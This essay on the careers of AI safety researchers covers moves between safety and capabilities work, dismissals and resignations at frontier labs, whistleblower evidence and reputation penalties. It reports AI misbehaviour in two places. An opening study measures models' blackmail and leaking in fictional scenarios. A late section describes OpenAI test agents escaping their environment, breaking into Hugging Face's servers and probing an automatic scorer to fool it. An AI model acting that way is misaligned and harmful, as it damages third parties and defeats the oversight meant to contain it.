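Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge tended to do better at simulated customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at refraining from blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the sample to 40 models, but the samples are too small to tell whether the change is real. Models with similar knowledge also differed in safety depending on which company had made them. This is encouraging for safety researchers because it suggests that a company's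 choices can affect safety separately from capability, though the study couldn't identify which choices mattered.

### People who moved between the two

The people who developed RLHF went on to different kinds of work. Tom Brown, a coauthor of the 2017 study, was first author of the GPT-3 paper and later cofounded Anthropic. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to concentrate on alignment theory and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, saying he wanted to focus on alignment. He moved to Thinking Machines Lab the following year.

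In 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from safety work to capabilities research on reasoning. Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had set up the company's Preparedness team in 2023 to test models for catastrophic risks before release. OpenAI told its staff that the new job was a "bigger role within the research organization", but a person who saw the announcement told The Information that it looked much less prominent than his old one.

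These cases suggest that technical skills transfer well between safety and capabilities work. Someone who can train a reward model can use it to make answers more honest or more popular. But all of these people had exceptional records in machine learning, so employers may have hired them for general talent. Mądry's case is especially weak evidence about the job market, because OpenAI already knew him well and no outside employer had to judge his safety record. Someone who has mainly written safety policies or reviewed incidents would probably find it harder to move into capabilities research.

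A record in both safety and capabilities gives a researcher more job options, but it also makes it easier for her lab to move her from safety to other work. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) mentions companies that encouraged applicants for jobs reducing catastrophic risks to try out for other roles.

### Should a safety researcher start at a frontier lab?

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. In a review it substantially updated in August 2024, it says frontier labs are among the best places to gain "career capital", meaning skills, connections and credentials that help a person later. Staff see the most advanced models up close and learn how the companies work. 80,000 Hours considers these benefits especially important for people early in their careers, who have less influence now and more years to use what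 they learn.

80,000 Hours' endorsement is cautious. The original version of its article, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, said that "many roles" had high potential to reduce risks, while the current version says "some roles". 80,000 Hours advises against most jobs that mainly speed up progress toward extremely powerful AI, unless the applicant greatly trusts the company. It also warns that social pressure from colleagues may change a person's views, and that high pay can make it hard to leave.

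One adviser whom 80,000 Hours quotes goes further and defends capabilities jobs as preparation for safety work. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS in 2021, so the adviser reasons that one more researcher would add only 1/6,000 to the field, while the experience might make her far more useful to safety later. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people could use it to justify unethical conduct, but does not rule it out. The calculation assumes an average researcher, and someone good enough to lead safety research later might speed up capabilities by much more than 1/6,000.

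Joe Rogero tells software engineers not to work at frontier labs at all, and he rejects even the cautious case for joining one. He once accepted that a lab was the best place to gain expertise, until a coworker pointed out how hard it was to get hired. He argues that anyone who can get a research job at a lab can probably already do good research elsewhere. He also considers labs poor places to learn because they have high turnover, confused management and little mentoring.

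His deeper objection is that most safety work at the labs helps them continue building more powerful models, or gives them an excuse to, without solving the hardest alignment problems. RLHF is one of his examples. He expects the pressure to change researchers' priorities even if they arrive determined to work only on safety. He would rather they joined independent research groups or worked on policy.

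80,000 Hours shares some of these concerns but thinks that certain lab jobs reduce risk even at a company that is dangerous overall. Safety researchers there can get stronger models, more computing power and better information than outside. Rogero acknowledges that labs have produced valuable safety research, but argues that they put far more effort into capabilities and will use any safety finding that advances them.

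80,000 Hours and Rogero agree more about the claim that taking a job does no harm because somebody else would otherwise take it, which both question. 80,000 Hours points out that a lab usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so that person's work probably makes a difference. Rogero adds that he wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on him not being too good at his job.

Rogero's point about the hiring bar seems too sweeping. Anthropic asked for only "some experience" in its alignment listing, and even an expert can learn from models that outsiders can't use. His argument is also mainly about skills, but a job at a famous lab can improve a researcher's record even if it teaches her nothing, because other employers know how hard the job is to get.

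How much it helps depends on where she applies. 80,000 Hours notes that governments and independent evaluators may worry about a candidate's history at a lab, especially if she still owns shares in it. She could sell the shares, if the company lets her, but an evaluator might still wonder whether she would be tough on her former colleagues.

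## What happens to researchers who object in public?

An outside evaluator may distrust a candidate for having worked at a frontier lab, and a lab may distrust her for having criticized one. The same record can help her with one audience and hurt her with the other. Bar-Isaac and Deb (2014), in *What is a good reputation?*, pointed out that a good reputation is then hard to define, and that a person's prospects need not improve steadily as her reputation moves in one direction.

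An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a lab would pay $500,000 to a researcher who would certainly never go public with a safety concern, and $100,000 to one who certainly would. A nonprofit would pay them $100,000 and $300,000. If each offer changes in proportion to the probability that she would go public, her better offer falls at first and then recovers:

| Probability that she would go public | Lab's offer | Nonprofit's offer | Better offer |
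|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $500,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| 50% | $300,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| 67% | $233,000 | $233,000 | $233,000 |
| 100% | $100,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |

The first signs that a researcher is outspoken greatly reduce what she can earn. Once employers think she is more than 67% likely to be outspoken, though, the nonprofit is her best option, and she earns more by removing any remaining doubt.

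A middling reputation, though the worst kind in this example, may be the best for a job that needs both sides' consent, such as testing models inside a lab on behalf of an outside evaluator. If the evaluator approves her with probability *p* and the lab approves her with probability 1 − *p*, her chance of getting both approvals is *p*(1 − *p*). That chance peaks at 25% when *p* is 50% and drops to 9% when *p* is 90%.

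### When each audience sees something different

Whether the two audiences see the same work also matters. *(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters* (Bar-Isaac and Deb, 2013) models a person who serves two audiences with opposite tastes. Its example is a manager who answers to a finance director and a marketing director, but it can also describe a researcher who writes two reports on every AI model her lab builds. Suppose labs want both reports to be gentle and safety organizations want both to be blunt.

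Each audience pays 1 for a report in the style it likes, *m* (between 0 and 1) for a balanced report, and nothing for a report in the opposite style. It pays for both reports in advance, based on what it expects them to be like, even if it will see only one. Some researchers are naturally blunt and others naturally gentle, and only the researcher knows which she is. Writing in her natural style costs her nothing, writing a balanced report costs her *c*, and writing in the opposite style costs her *C*, which is at least *c*. If she ignored her reputation, she would write both reports in her natural style, and the audiences would pay her 2 in total.

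Suppose *m* is 0.8, *c* is 0.2, *C* is 0.5 and her discount factor δ is 0.9. The best outcome in each situation is then:

| | Each audience sees one report | Both audiences see both reports |
|---|---|---|
| What she writes | A gentle report for labs and a blunt one for safety organizations | Two balanced reports |
| Total pay | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Cost to her | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| What she is left with | 1.5 | 2.8 |

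When labs and safety organizations each see only their own report, the researcher tells both what they want to hear. But each knows that she is doing the same for the other, so neither pays her extra for it. She can't stop, because a lab that received a blunt report would conclude that she is blunt by nature and pay her nothing from then on. Balanced reports don't work either, because a naturally blunt researcher could please the safety organizations by making their report blunter, at no loss to herself and without the labs ever knowing.

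When both audiences see everything, catering to one means alienating the other, so a balanced approach can last. The condition for this is

c ≤ δ(2m − 1)

With these numbers, the right side is 0.54, so a cost of 0.2 is low enough. The condition requires *m* to be more than one-half, so each audience must value a balanced report at more than half of what it would pay for its favorite kind. Even when the condition holds, she might write both reports in her natural style instead of balancing them. But that would leave her with 2, so caring about her reputation never makes her worse off when everyone sees the same work.

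Because frontier labs are secretive, researchers tend to end up in the worse situation, where their two audiences see different work. Managers read a researcher's internal memos, while safety organizations read her papers and hear her talks, and each side may suspect that she tells the other something different. In the published version of their paper, Bar-Isaac and Deb (2014) concluded that a person who can't get both audiences to see the same work may do best to give up on one of them. A researcher who resigns and denounces the whole industry has more or less given up on the managers.

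In the model, the audiences want exactly opposite things, which is too extreme an assumption for AI. Labs hire safety researchers partly because they want to hear bad news before their customers do. The model also leaves out the public. Two balanced reports might satisfy both labs and safety organizations and still be too mild to prevent an accident.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 labs and safety organizations had to decide what to make of OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in July.

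All three had records that outsiders could see. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. Before joining OpenAI, they had started a paper with researchers from across the industry on monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering.

OpenAI said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information. It said that it had dismissed them after "a thorough investigation" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026) and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company did not disclose what each person had done. It claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct with several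 violations, and it did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

Korbak said a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He said OpenAI told him, but never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was auditing the Hugging Face incident at the company's request. He was METR's technical contact, so he considered talking to it his job.

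Wang said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni published on October 8, says that she had been given this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. It also says that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

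Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three denied leaking a story to The Information about a new model design that would be harder to monitor, and said the story had undermined their own work.

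These accounts agree that Korbak talked to METR, Balesni shared documents and Wang opened the email. They differ mostly on whether OpenAI's rules allowed it. The researchers wrote that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while they worked on it. Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what information was shared. Joshua Achiam, who had left his job as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, made a similar point in a post quoted in 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He did not think safety researchers should be free to reveal any technical secret, but he thought the type of information was crucial to whether such drastic action was justified.

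A later employer can't be sure whether a lab dismissed a researcher for carelessness with secrets or for criticism. Suppose 5% of researchers are careless with secrets, and a lab dismisses 40% of those and 1% of the careful ones. The probability that a dismissed researcher is careless is 68%. If the lab also uses its information rules to remove critics, and so dismisses 4% of careful researchers, the probability falls to 34%. A dismissal therefore hurts a researcher's reputation less if employers suspect the lab of using those rules as a pretext.

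Rivals may also disregard an accusation. Thinking Machines Lab reportedly dismissed Barret Zoph, a cofounder, for "unethical conduct". He went straight to OpenAI, where an executive said the move had been in the works for several weeks (Fortune, 2026). Zoph was not a dissenter, and nobody accused OpenAI's three researchers of unethical conduct. But his case suggests that a lab that wants someone badly enough will trust its own judgment over a rival's.

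The three researchers were most worried about the colleagues they left behind. They wrote that people at OpenAI had become afraid to speak up or to keep working with outside safety organizations. Wang said the lesson for staff was that anyone who did either could be next, without being told why. These accounts come from people with a grievance, and nobody has measured how OpenAI's staff reacted.

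There is still good reason to expect some effect. If dismissal would cost a researcher $2 million in pay and shares, an extra 1% risk of it costs her $20,000 on average. A call to an outside evaluator will rarely do that much for her career, so she might stop calling even if she thinks OpenAI is probably telling the truth about the firings. Clear rules would let her make the call without risking her job. The letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

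Dissent may be safer in a large group. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition about the speed of AI development. An employer can learn little about any one person from a signature next to hundreds of others, and can't easily fire 394 people at once.

Korbak continued to speak publicly after he lost his job. Petryszyn (2026), in *Zwolniony z OpenAI Polak ostrzega*, reported Korbak's warning that people are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Press coverage in October did not mention a new employer for any of the three.

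### Resignation, dismissal and disclosure

Outsiders learn different things about a researcher depending on how she leaves. If she resigns in protest, they learn what she objects to and perhaps what she was willing to give up. If the lab dismisses her, they learn what the lab thinks of her. An accusation of leaking raises the narrower question of whether she can keep a secret, which matters to every lab, including those that share her views on safety.

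| Person | Employer and year | How the person left | Accused of mishandling information? | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Google, 2020 | Dismissal, by her account; resignation, by Google's | No | Founded a nonprofit research institute |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI, 2024 | Dismissal | Yes | Founded an investment fund |
| Pavel Izmailov | OpenAI, 2024 | Dismissal | Yes | Anthropic and New York University |
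| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | Resignation | No | Founded a nonprofit that forecasts AI |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, 2024 | Resignation | No | Anthropic |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, 2026 | Resignation | No | Said he was leaving the industry |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | OpenAI, 2026 | Dismissal | Yes | Not reported in October |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, 2026 | Resignation | No | Not reported in October |

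Leike's departure appears to have harmed his career the least. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, as Fortune (2024) reported. Anthropic hired him within weeks to lead similar work. His criticism was aimed at OpenAI, so a rival could count it in his favor.

Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had left a month earlier because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later said it would not take back shares that former employees had already earned. He later founded the AI Futures Project, which became known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might overtake people. His willingness to give up the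 money probably made him more credible to readers and donors.

Aschenbrenner's case resembles the one from 2026. OpenAI fired him and Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which described an internal power struggle in the background. Silicon UK said it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

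Aschenbrenner later gave his side in an interview, which thezvi summarized in *OpenAI #8*. He said he received an official warning for sending the board a memo about the danger of foreign spies stealing company secrets, and that the company questioned him about his loyalty before firing him. By his account, the supposed leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comment after checking it for sensitive details. Two years later, Balesni described his own conduct in similar terms.

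Neither man had to leave AI. Aschenbrenner published a long essay on the coming of superintelligence and started a fund that was managing more than $1.5 billion by 2025. Investors apparently cared more about his ability to predict AI's progress than about OpenAI's accusation. Izmailov's case is better evidence about labs, since Anthropic hired him despite the accusation.

Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team and co-wrote a paper about the risks of large language models. Google wanted her to withdraw it or remove her name. She set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation, though she said it had fired her. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with money from philanthropic foundations. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes her case as part of a pattern in which technology companies set up teams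 to study the harm they might do, lose interest and cut the funding, then break up the teams after some of the staff speak out.

Coxon, unlike most of the others, had a capabilities record, having spent three years on pre-training at OpenAI and then Anthropic. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that when he resigned in September 2026, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and said he was leaving the industry. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his shares there would have vested (become his to keep). Someone who only wanted attention could have waited for the shares, so leaving early makes his sincerity easier to believe. However, he still owned shares in OpenAI, which may have made it easier to afford giving up the Anthropic shares.

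Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. His resignation post had more than 115 million views within days. It also helped unite three senators with very different views on AI behind one bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). When he appeared on television that week, ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduced him as a former safety researcher. He had spent three years on capabilities work, so his public resignation alone had apparently given him a safety record.

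Robinson's objections were more specific. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches and led the drafting of its current framework for handling catastrophic risks. In an October essay in *The Atlantic*, he wrote that the company's culture was broken. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he said OpenAI's habit of releasing models and fixing problems afterward guarantees failures that grow with the systems' abilities. He wanted AI labs to be as rigorous as nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices, The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported.

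An essay like Robinson's may be valuable to a government institute or an evaluator because it shows knowledge of how a lab makes safety decisions but reveals no secrets. It might even appeal to a rival lab that wants to improve its own procedures.

### Who speaks out, and who gets noticed

These careers look good on the whole, but they are a poor guide to what would happen to an ordinary researcher. A person who expects to find another job easily has less to fear from speaking out, so well-known researchers probably do it more. Journalists also report on the later careers of famous people but not on those of others.

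News coverage can overstate how well researchers do after objecting in public if journalists mostly follow up on the famous ones. Suppose 100 researchers object, and 20 of them are famous. If 90% of the famous researchers and 40% of the others find good jobs afterwards, the rate for the whole group is 50%. If journalists follow up on all of the famous researchers but only a tenth of the others, the rate among the people they cover is about 76%. Even complete records of those who objected could make objecting look safer than it is, because the researchers with the most to lose would have kept quiet.

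Money also biases who objects in public. Some readers of Robinson's essay complained that people in AI seem to discover their consciences once they are rich, and one proposed that anyone who leaves a lab on moral grounds should disclose how many shares they own and have sold. The complaint is unfair as a judgment of any particular person, but objecting is easier for people with money. A researcher whose shares have vested can go a year without work, while a new hire with rent to pay, or a visa that depends on her job, may not be able to.

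Colleagues who left quietly offer a comparison with the public critics. In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated in an interview with Fortune (2024) that about half of the roughly 30 OpenAI staff working on the safety of very powerful AI had left within months. He also described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about such risks. Few of those who left had criticized the company as sharply as he and Leike had. John Schulman, who left more quietly, went to Anthropic, as Leike did. For researchers of their standing, open criticism did not seem to make that move harder, though two cases are too few to generalize from.

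News coverage may also skew the evidence in the other direction. A dismissal involving a security guard makes a better story than a manager who listens to an objection and changes the plan, so successful dissent inside labs may go largely unreported.

### Whistleblowers in other industries

The best-known figures on what happens to employees who expose wrongdoing come from research on corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who first exposed each one. Employees exposed 17% of the cases that were revealed by someone outside top management. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reportedly lost their job, quit under pressure or had to accept significantly different duties.

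Their sample has an advantage over a list of famous dissenters because it starts with the frauds, so a whistleblower did not need a successful later career to be included. But it excludes people whose warnings came to nothing, and it relies partly on whistleblowers' own accounts. The evidence also mainly concerns how the old employer treated them, rather than how the job market did.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales also looked for career rewards and found them generally weak, except for journalists who broke very big stories. Explicit rewards seemed to work better. A person who exposes fraud against the American government can receive a share of the money it recovers, and such cases are common in health care because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those elsewhere.

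Unlike an accountant who reports fraud, an AI researcher who objects on safety grounds often can't point to a crime, so employers may see the objection as a difference of opinion. But the researcher can turn to employers and donors whose main purpose is to prevent the kind of harm she warns about, which the accountant can't, and many researchers also have skills that competing labs want. The 82% figure is probably a better guide to how a researcher's current employer will treat her than to her chances of finding another job.

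### What the law protects

In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection against retaliation and said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many AI risks are not yet regulated.

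California has since filled part of this gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. The largest developers must also offer a way to report anonymously inside the company. In the European Union, existing whistleblower protections have also covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. A proposed US federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover a wider group of workers than California's act does.

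California's law protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which might not include a pre-training researcher such as Coxon. It covers reports to the authorities or to people inside the company with the relevant responsibility, but not a post on X, a magazine essay or a conversation with METR. A researcher who wants legal protection therefore has to use channels that other employers can't see, so she gives up most of the reputation she might have gained. Even the best law against retaliation applies mainly to her current employer, because it is almost impossible to prove that another lab rejected her for speaking out.

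### Where a critic can still work

Prominent AI researchers who dissent publicly still seem able to find work, but often in another part of the job market. Of the five people in the table who left before 2026, two went to Anthropic and three founded their own organizations. None returned to the company they had left. There is too little evidence to say whether less prominent researchers fare as well.

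A researcher's options depend partly on whom they criticize. Leike objected to how one lab set its priorities, and a competitor was glad to hire him. Coxon objected to the AI race and named both of his employers, so another frontier lab that hired him would have to overlook a criticism that also applies to it. The more general a researcher's objection, the more they depend on universities, governments and donors, which pay less and can seldom offer as much computing power.

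Her options also depend on whether labs trust her to keep secrets. Independent evaluators and government institutes are natural employers for someone dismissed after a dispute about safety, and Wang and Balesni have worked for such organizations. But evaluators need access to confidential models, and labs decide how much to give them. An evaluator that admires her conduct might still hesitate to hire her if it fears that her former lab would deny her access.

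## Does a record of unsafe conduct follow a person to the next job?

A researcher who skips a safety test, or lets a risky experiment continue after a warning, usually stays anonymous, unlike one who criticizes her lab in public. Her unsafe conduct hurts her job prospects only if someone notices the harm and blames her as well as her lab. Later employers also have to learn of it and care enough to turn her down or pay her less.

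Because all four things have to happen, the penalty she can expect may be small even if none of them is especially unlikely. Suppose that unsafe conduct would cost her $1 million in later pay if everything came out and employers minded. She thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone notices the harm, a 30% chance that the blame then reaches her, a 50% chance that a later employer hears of it and a 50% chance that the employer minds. Her expected loss is

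0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $37,500

She might accept that loss to finish an important experiment on time. If any one of the probabilities is zero, the penalty is also zero, however much employers care about safety.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI researchers. The best evidence on what happens after misconduct comes from financial advisers, executives and scientists.

### Advisers who find another firm

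Market discipline has a good chance of working on American financial advisers, because a public register lists their misconduct by name. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used the register to follow the country's advisers, about 1.2 million people, from 2005 to 2015. Misconduct included disciplinary action by regulators and customer complaints that ended in a payment. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15% did.

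Egan and colleagues compared what happened to advisers after misconduct with ordinary turnover in the industry:

| | No misconduct | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed with the firm | 81% | 52% |
| Left the firm | 19% | 48% |
| Share of leavers who joined another firm within a year | 52% | 44% |

Firms clearly punish misconduct, since advisers are far more likely to leave after it. But offenders who leave are only eight percentage points less likely than other advisers who leave to be at a new firm within a year. When the rows are combined, about 73% of offenders were still in the industry a year later, compared with 91% of other advisers.

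The eight-point gap may understate how reluctant employers are. Some of the blameless leavers presumably retired or changed occupation by choice, so those who wanted another job in finance probably found one more than 52% of the time.

Financial advisers who found new jobs after misconduct tended to take pay cuts of about 10%, according to InvestmentNews' *Your pay could suffer in the wake of your company's corporate scandal*. Egan and colleagues found that the firms that hired them also had more misconduct among their existing staff. Their explanation is that some firms use a clean reputation to attract clients who check for misconduct, while others serve clients who don't. Misconduct was most common at firms with retail customers and in counties with many elderly people and low levels of education.

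A third of the advisers with a record had more than one offense, and Egan and colleagues calculated that prior offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Later employers therefore had good reason to care about the register, but many hired offenders anyway. Making a record public is thus not enough if some employers can profit by ignoring it.

### When the blame spreads too far

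The market can also punish people who did nothing wrong. Groysberg, Lin and Serafeim (2017), in *Does Financial Misconduct Affect the Future Compensation of Alumni Managers?*, studied executives who had left a company years before its financial misconduct and had no part in it. They used a global headhunting firm's data on more than 2,000 executives, of whom 18% had at least one such company on their résumés. After adjustment for other differences, that group received about 4% less cash pay in a new job than the rest, or roughly $12,000 less a year, according to *The Impact Scandal Has On Your Career*. Finance executives lost about 10%.

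Serafeim and Groysberg reported that the penalty was larger for senior people, for recent scandals and for executives whose jobs had been close to the misconduct. This suggests that employers treat the company's name as a clue to what a candidate might have known or tolerated. But companies heading for a scandal may have hired somewhat weaker managers all along, and that explanation is hard to rule out.

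A penalty that falls on everyone at a lab gives each person little reason to be careful. Suppose a lab has 500 people who each earn $400,000, and a scandal would cut their pay by 4%, or $8 million a year in total. If one researcher could reduce the chance of the scandal by one percentage point, she would reduce her colleagues' combined expected loss by almost $80,000 a year, but her own by only $160.

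She does have a reason to leave a lab that looks careless, or not to join one. Tuck School of Business' *Corporate Scandals Increase Employee Turnover, Study Finds* describes a study of 735 large American companies between 2013 and 2020. In the study, more employees left after regulators penalized their company for harming people other than shareholders. If the most careful employees are the first to leave, a scandal could make a company less safe.

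Blame is easier to assign to individuals in science than in business, because papers carry their authors' names. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The career effects of scandal*, studied faculty members who had a paper retracted (withdrawn by the journal). Citations to their earlier, unretracted papers fell by 10% on average compared with those of similar authors without a retraction. The earlier papers hadn't changed, so the drop is a fairly clean measure of other scientists revising their opinion of the author, as employers do in Holmstrom's model.

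Azoulay and colleagues found that eminent scientists suffered a larger penalty than less distinguished ones when a retraction was for fraud or misconduct, but not when it was for an honest mistake. A famous scientist has more reputation to lose, and proof of dishonesty casts doubt on all the work that earned it. In *The Retraction Penalty* (2013), Lu, Jin and colleagues found that authors who reported the error themselves lost no citations to their earlier work.

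Hussinger and Pellens (2019), in *Guilt by association*, found that scientific misconduct harms the offender's earlier collaborators. Citations are only a rough guide to a career, since a tenured professor can lose 10% of them and keep the same job and salary.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest recent test of whether unsafe conduct hurts an AI career began with a safety test at OpenAI. In July 2026, the company was measuring how well its AI agents could find and exploit security weaknesses when the agents got out of the testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They gained control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI said it had not intended the escape or the breach.

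About 700 agents took part. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

People at OpenAI had several chances to intervene. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, pieced together a sequence of 64 days from the first warning signs to the discovery that one last copy of a model was still running. Their account and Axios' describe the decisions, but barely identify the people who made them:

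| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI | Who was responsible, as described |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Someone saw agents using the internet without permission, but nobody stopped them | An internal team |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff let the test continue | On-call staff |
| July 5–7 | A second alert revealed a serious breach of an internal system, and the tests resumed after partial fixes | OpenAI |
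| July 19–20 | Another alert led to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI |

Whether anyone noticed the harm depended partly on luck. OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week after it happened, when Hugging Face had already disclosed it. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its data was safe. Outsiders might never have heard of the break-in if the victim had been a small business with no security staff, or if the damage had stayed inside OpenAI.

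OpenAI later published a 37-page report and gave outside researchers access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. Platformer pointed out that American law did not require this much disclosure. But the outside report, by METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, covered only July 7–13. It did not assess the company's safeguards or its investigation, so it is little help in identifying which employees were at fault.

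Public blame has fallen mostly on OpenAI as a company. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stressed gaps in monitoring and governance. Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries into OpenAI, and that Delaware had sent it a subpoena. Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) reported that a nonprofit had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking for a court order rather than damages.

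The exception is Sam Altman, the chief executive. Alabama's attorney general named both him and the company in announcing an investigation, and Altman declined senators' invitation to testify.

Nguyen and colleagues object that the popular description of agents as "rogue" draws attention away from the people who set the goals and chose the safeguards. They want investigators to start with management's decisions. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, American computer-crime law would probably cover these actions if a person had carried them out, but it is difficult to apply here because no individual operator directed the intrusion.

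Nguyen and colleagues are right that people made the important decisions. But if investigators took their advice, most of the blame would go to executives, and the on-call staff who let the test continue would probably stay anonymous. That may be fair, since those staff knew much less in June than readers of the report did in August. OpenAI said only "with the benefit of hindsight" that early signals could have triggered a faster response.

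No published account discussed here reports that anyone lost a job, a promotion or pay for running or resuming the tests. The October dismissals of Korbak and Balesni, who had helped investigate the incident, are not known to have been for that reason. OpenAI may have disciplined others privately, and the government inquiries could still reveal names.

Later employers may learn more than the public does. Frontier AI is a small field, and a lab that wants to hire someone from OpenAI's security team can ask former colleagues who was on call in June. But they may protect their friends or repeat rumors, so this would be an unreliable way to assign blame.

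It is less clear that a rival lab would mind. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed after the incident that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Their managers might see a candidate who let a test run too long as unlucky, or even value her for what she learned. A government institute or an independent evaluator would probably be stricter, especially if she had ignored a clear warning. As with advisers, her prospects would then depend on which part of the market she applied to.

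### Registers, references and signatures

Some industries have rules for recording misconduct, or for naming the responsible person before anything goes wrong, instead of relying on rumor.

BrokerCheck, the register that Egan and colleagues used, is the most open of these. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, runs it. When a broker leaves, the firm has 30 days to report why, and the register also shows many customer complaints and regulatory penalties. Anyone can look up a broker for free, but many ordinary investors don't know they can, according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*. This may be one reason offenders find work again so easily.

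The register also gives brokers a strong incentive to get their records erased. *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) examined 6,660 requests to remove complaints. Brokers who had already had a complaint removed were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. The procedure is meant to clear brokers of false complaints, but it evidently also removed some useful warnings.

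In Britain, the record passes between employers instead of being made public. Since 2017, a bank filling a senior job, or certain other jobs in which a person could do serious harm, has had to ask for references from everyone who employed the candidate in the past six years. A previous employer must disclose any breach of the regulators' conduct rules that led to discipline. If it discovers misconduct after the person has left, it must correct the reference, and it can't agree to stay silent as part of a settlement. Regulators wanted to stop "rolling bad apples", people who resign quietly from one bank and start again at another.

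There is little evidence that this works. When Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated its wider rules on individual accountability in 2020, around 95% of the firms it surveyed said the rules had improved people's behavior. But those firms were answering their own regulator, and the survey had no comparison group and did not isolate the effect of references. A bank also need not report suspicions it hasn't verified, so an employee who resigns early in an investigation may leave with a clean reference.

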